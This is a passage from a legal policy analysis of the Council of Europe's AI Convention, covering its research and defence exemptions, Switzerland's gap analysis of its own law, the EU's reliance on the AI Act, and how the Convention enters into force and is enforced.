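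Whether the model counts as "made available" matters only for some internal uses. If the company screens job applicants with the model, it is not doing research, so the exemption does not apply even if the model does not count as made available. If engineers use the model to write code for its successor, they are probably doing research and development, so the exemption would depend on what "made available" means and on whether the work could interfere with anyone's rights.

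An earlier proposal, Option A of December 2023, would have made it easier to decide which activities are exempt. It covered research when systems were "tested or otherwise used" in ways that could interfere with rights. The final text replaced this with "testing or similar activities", which fits routine internal use less well. A government that wants to avoid the uncertainty can define that phrase in its own law.

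### National defence

Article 3(4) is the broadest exemption. It places matters relating to national defence outside the Convention, with no exception for risky testing and no reference to human rights. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. They add in paragraph 36 that international law may still cover military AI. If a company adapts a military navigation system for delivery drones, the civilian use is not a defence matter, so the Convention can apply to it.

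Babická and Giacomin do not think that the Statute justifies excluding defence completely. The Council of Europe has no say over weapons or military operations, but its human rights rules apply to them. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states depart from some obligations in wartime, which would be unnecessary if the treaty did not apply in war. This is a good argument that the negotiators could have covered some defence activities. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) agreed and proposed deleting the defence exclusion in Article 3(4), but the proposal failed.

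Amnesty also wanted the treaty to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. That was an ambitious demand for a general treaty on AI and human rights. PACE had concluded in 2023 that rules for such weapons should be negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a separate disarmament treaty. But that does not justify exempting a defence ministry's other AI systems.

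### What the exemptions mean for legislation

The Convention does not require a state to legislate on an exempt activity, whether the state chooses direct application or other appropriate measures for companies. Norway, for example, chose direct application, but this does not oblige it to regulate a contractor's work for its intelligence service. A national AI law can still cover such work, and Babická and Giacomin urge states to apply the Convention to research and defence as far as possible.

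Other treaties may require legislation where the AI Convention does not. If an intelligence service in a Council of Europe member state uses face recognition without a legal basis, parliament may have to provide one under the European Convention on Human Rights. A government could also misclassify activities as exempt. If it treats all counter-terrorism policing as national security, it could ratify without the complaints procedures and risk controls that the AI Convention requires for much of that work.

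## Checking whether existing law is enough

Once a government knows which activities the Convention covers, it must check whether its current law already meets the obligations for them. The answer depends heavily on the country's constitution and regulators. Switzerland is the best available test of whether a state can ratify on existing law, because it has published a detailed comparison of its law with the Convention's requirements.

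### Making the comparison

The comparison starts with the risk assessment that the drafters expect. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says in paragraph 18 that this assessment should consider imbalances of power that could widen inequality. The government can then take the obligations one at a time, note any law, regulator or court decision that already meets each one, and decide what to do about those that are unmet.

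Under paragraphs 19 to 21, governments can pass a statute or rely on guidance and case law. They can also clarify an existing law, enforce it better, make existing remedies easier to use, set standards or agree rules with industry. General laws on data protection or discrimination count even if they don't mention AI. According to paragraph 13, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights, so governments have the narrower task of checking whether people's existing rights still protect them when an AI system is involved.

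The right measure depends on what is missing. Suppose a country bans discrimination in hiring, and employers start screening applicants with AI. If employers doubt that the ban covers software, guidance from the equality regulator may be enough. If the regulator can inspect the software but has nobody who understands it, it needs staff and money. If the regulator has no power to demand the software's records, the country would probably need a statute, because guidance cannot normally give an authority powers that parliament has not granted.

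Paragraph 20 allows "appropriate administrative measures" wherever the treaty mentions measures, but the Convention does not override national rules on who can impose legal duties. If a country's constitution lets only parliament impose duties on companies, a ministry cannot rely on paragraph 20 to impose them itself. Two countries with the same gap may therefore need different measures to fill it.

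### Duties that no declaration removes

A state that chooses other appropriate measures for companies must still make the full comparison for public authorities and the contractors that act for them. Internal instructions can meet some of the public-sector obligations. A minister can usually order an agency to test a system before using it, for instance. A statute becomes more likely when AI helps to decide what people are entitled to. Switzerland's Federal Office of Justice explains where Swiss law draws the line in the Bundesamt für Justiz's *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), its analysis of what the Convention would mean for federal law:

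- Tools that translate documents or share out work among staff need no legal basis beyond the law that gives the authority its task. The same probably goes for chatbots that only provide information.
- A system that drafts a text for an official to check probably needs a basis in written law, though not necessarily an act of parliament.
- Wholly or partly automated decisions need a basis in an act of parliament if they can seriously interfere with fundamental rights.

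These rules come from the Swiss constitution and apply whether or not Switzerland ratifies the Convention. They still matter for ratification, because a government that finds an agency using AI without a proper legal basis must fix this before it can claim to comply with it.

Article 26, on independent oversight, is even more likely to require legislation. Many countries have a data protection authority, but some AI systems can harm people without processing personal data. A state that relies on existing bodies has to check that they together cover the whole Convention, have enough powers and technical expertise, and cooperate. The Bundesamt für Justiz found that Switzerland has several independent supervisors but none that covers everything. It concluded that the legislature would have to extend the remit of one or more of them, or create a new one, and define its powers.

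If another country's human rights commission can already investigate both ministries and companies, the government may only need to give it more money and technical staff. But a country with no such body still needs a statute, even if it chooses "other appropriate measures" for companies.

### Switzerland's answer

A Swiss federal working group concluded in 2019 that the general legal framework could in principle cope with AI. In November 2023 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, ordered a new review, partly because AI had spread to many more areas. The Federal Office of Justice completed its analysis in August 2024 and found gaps. The table gives its main examples.

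| State of Swiss law | Articles of the Convention | What ratification would require |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough for now | 5 (democratic processes and the rule of law), 19 (public consultation) | No legislation |
| Relevant rules exist but do not go far enough | 8 (transparency and oversight), 13 (safe innovation), 14 (remedies), 15 (procedural safeguards) | Changes to existing rules |
| Only scattered rules | 16 (risk management), 26 (oversight mechanisms) | New measures |

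The justice office was cautious about the last row, concluding that the legislature could consider new measures. Switzerland's communications office (BAKOM in German, OFCOM in English) was firmer. According to its *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the report that prepared the government's decision, Switzerland would have to create new legal bases for both articles. BAKOM's wording fits the evidence better, at least on Article 26, where the justice office's own detailed commentary calls for legislation.

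#### Why a data protection assessment is not enough

A law that seems to satisfy Article 16 of the Convention may fall short when the two are compared in detail. For example, Swiss data protection law already requires companies and federal bodies to assess the impact of data processing that poses a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights. A government might list this requirement as its risk management framework without making that comparison.

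The justice office (Bundesamt für Justiz) rejected that argument in its workshop factsheets, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). The assessment does not cover AI systems trained and used without personal data. It also mainly protects privacy and related rights, and does not directly cover others, such as protection from discrimination, especially in the private sector. In the loan example, a Swiss bank might have to assess how it handles applicants' data, but not whether its scoring model disadvantages an ethnic group.

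Enforcement is also weak. A company that skips the assessment faces no direct penalty, although the data protection commissioner can order the company to carry out the assessment and threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs. Companies don't have to consult the commissioner about remaining high risks if they have consulted their own data protection adviser, so private companies very rarely do so.

Swiss law does better on bans, because Article 16(4) only requires a state to consider whether to ban some uses of AI and leaves the decision to the state. The constitution already forbids public authorities from interfering with fundamental rights without a legal basis. Companies are not subject to that rule, so Switzerland would need explicit legislation if it decided to ban, say, emotion recognition in shops.

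#### How far Swiss law would cover companies

The Bundesamt für Justiz doubted that Switzerland could deal with private-sector risks through circulars or voluntary codes alone. New duties can restrict companies' economic freedom, which the constitution protects, so they generally need a basis in an act of parliament. The office also doubted that self-regulation would achieve the Convention's aims unless the state required or supported it. It found no other suitable measures, so it assumed that Switzerland would apply the Convention's provisions to companies. That assumption does not commit the government, which has not yet made an Article 3 declaration.

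However, the office interpreted direct application narrowly. The provisions would apply between private parties only where fundamental rights have "horizontal effect". This means that rights which normally protect people from the state also apply between private persons, directly or through private law. For example, a robot mower that cuts only half the lawn would normally fall outside the Convention because it does not interfere with its owner's fundamental rights.

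The loan applicant is a harder case. If Swiss law gives customers little protection from discrimination by banks, the horizontal-effect test could leave that weakness in place, because existing law would determine how far the Convention reaches. The office can cite paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report in support, because the drafters did not want to create new human rights. But every Party has to address the risks of private-sector AI, and a gap in domestic law is a poor reason not to. The office accepts that court decisions or Switzerland's other treaties, including those on racial discrimination and disability, could expand the test.

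The Federal Council took a similar position in an answer to parliament of 14 May 2025, which appears in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*. It said the new rules would mainly affect public bodies and would cover companies where their activities could affect fundamental rights.

#### The least that Switzerland could do

BAKOM gave the government three options. It could continue to regulate sector by sector without ratifying, ratify with either minimal or more extensive changes to the law, or ratify and follow the EU's AI Act. Even the minimal version would need measures that apply across sectors. BAKOM suggested what it might contain:

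- a public register of the AI systems that the state uses
- a duty to inform people about partly automated decisions, where the law now covers only fully automated ones
- impact assessments for public bodies and a limited group of companies
- oversight by existing authorities, such as the financial regulator, with power to investigate but not to issue decisions or penalties

The last item may not be enough. Article 26 requires adequate powers. If an authority finds that a bank's lending model discriminates but cannot order the bank to stop using it, the authority has to rely on someone else to act. This could still work if the courts or another regulator could act on its findings.

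The Swiss government decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the convention. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025) announced that Switzerland would make the necessary legal changes while continuing work on sectors such as healthcare and transport. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, a bill was to be ready for consultation by the end of 2026, but OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 28 October, puts the consultation in spring 2027, so there is no published draft yet. The bill will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Parliament must then approve ratification, and voters can demand a referendum on it, so Switzerland is unlikely to ratify before 2028.

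Voluntary measures will supplement the bill. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 meeting discussed industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards. OFCOM has since published a guide, with model text at three levels of detail, to help companies and associations write their own AI codes.

Switzerland also has reasons to regulate AI that are unrelated to the Convention. Its trade agreement with the EU on product testing covers 20 product sectors, and BAKOM found that the AI Act affects 12 of them. Swiss manufacturers could therefore benefit from rules that match the Act. However, the Convention does not require such rules, and the government decided against using the Act as its model.

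Switzerland would almost certainly have needed new legislation even with the private-sector opt-out. The opt-out could have reduced the new duties for companies, but the gaps in oversight and in rules for public authorities would have remained. The analysis covered only federal law, so there may be more gaps in the cantons, which would have to implement the Convention in their own areas of responsibility.

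### The EU's reliance on the AI Act

The EU was already working on most of the law it would need to meet the Convention before the Convention existed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act to create common rules for the EU market in April 2021, a year before the CAI began negotiating. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk assessment and documentation, overlap with Article 16 of the Convention.

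The AI Act is a weaker match for Articles 14 and 15 because it is mainly a product safety law and, as BAKOM notes, gives individuals few rights of their own. A loan applicant needs a way to challenge a refusal as well as a well-documented scoring model. The reference to other EU law in the EU's declaration therefore matters, since data protection law already gives people some rights against fully automated decisions.

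The EU has also delayed the provisions that matter most for risk management. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. This does not put the EU in breach of the Convention, which is not yet in force. But if the Convention enters into force before those dates, the EU will be bound to manage risks before the main rules it intended to use apply, and will have to rely on other laws in the meantime. The delay also shows a weakness of using a law made for other reasons, because EU legislators can change how the EU implements the Convention by amending the Act.

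### Norway, Ukraine and the states that wanted flexibility

A declaration does not prove that a government has compared its law with the Convention. In the Council of Europe's record of declarations, Norway promised direct application without naming any law. Norway adopts much of the EU's market legislation through the European Economic Area. If it adopts the AI Act this way, it could use the Act to implement the Convention, as the EU does, though it would have adopted the Act mainly for trade.

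Ukraine's declaration is no more informative about whether its law is sufficient. It excludes the territory Russia occupies, where Ukraine could not enforce its law anyway.

In 2024, BAKOM described the AI policies of the countries that had pressed for more flexibility. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred to regulate AI sector by sector, which fits well with relying on existing regulators. The UK had also set aside more than £100 million for AI governance. Canada was working on a general AI law, while Japan and the United States relied on voluntary guidelines for companies. None of these domestic policies amounts to an official finding that existing law satisfies the Convention.

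Some of these policies soon changed. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued, and President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI the same month. In May 2025, Japan passed a law to promote AI, but it contains no penalties for companies. A government therefore has to make the comparison when it ratifies, because the measures it had in mind when it signed may no longer exist.

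Even the United States could not ratify with only voluntary guidelines for companies. It would still need adequate measures for public-sector AI and one or more bodies that satisfy Article 26. Determining whether it already has these would mean checking what agencies do in practice.

### When the Convention could take effect

The EU ratified the Convention in May 2026 at a Committee of Ministers meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). As of 23 October, the Council of Europe's treaty record showed no other ratification among the 21 signatories. The Convention cannot have taken effect in November 2025, as some websites claim, because nobody had ratified it by then.

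The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the total of five but not towards the three that must come from member states. At least three of the next four ratifications must therefore come from members. Fifteen members have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

After the fifth signatory ratifies, three months must pass, and the Convention then enters into force on the first day of the next month. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. A government still comparing its laws with the Convention has time to fill the gaps, and legislating first is safer than ratifying and hoping that parliament will act.

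### How an inadequate answer would come to light

No international body checks a state's laws before it ratifies. The first formal check is the report that Article 24 requires within two years of the Convention binding a Party, with further reports at regular intervals. The first report must cover public authorities as well as companies. Even the EU's first report cannot be due before February 2029.

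The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of the Parties' representatives and decides what form the reports take. Under Article 23, it can recommend how Parties should interpret or apply the Convention, and it can propose amendments. The Bundesamt für Justiz points out that a recommendation can express a shared understanding that Parties should take into account in good faith. For example, if the Conference recommended that impact assessments cover discrimination, a government that relied on a narrow data protection assessment would have a harder time defending its position.

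But the Conference cannot fine a Party, order it to pass a law or overturn its Article 3 declaration. Its members are governments, which may hesitate to criticise a weak report if their own is no better. If two Parties disagree about whether one of them has done enough, Article 29 directs them to negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice. Neither can use that article to force the other to go to court.

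People affected by AI cannot count on suing under the Convention either. The Bundesamt für Justiz considers the Convention's provisions too general to apply directly in Switzerland, so a Swiss loan applicant would have to rely on national law or the European Convention on Human Rights. If the government missed a gap in national law, the applicant may have no effective way to complain about it.

The national oversight bodies under Article 26 are especially important because they can examine actual AI systems and may discover a problem years before the Conference of the Parties reads about it. But a government that wrongly decides its existing regulators are good enough also weakens the bodies most likely to reveal the mistake. Before ratification, a parliament can test the government's answer by asking for the full article-by-article comparison and asking each regulator whether it has the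 powers the government says it has.
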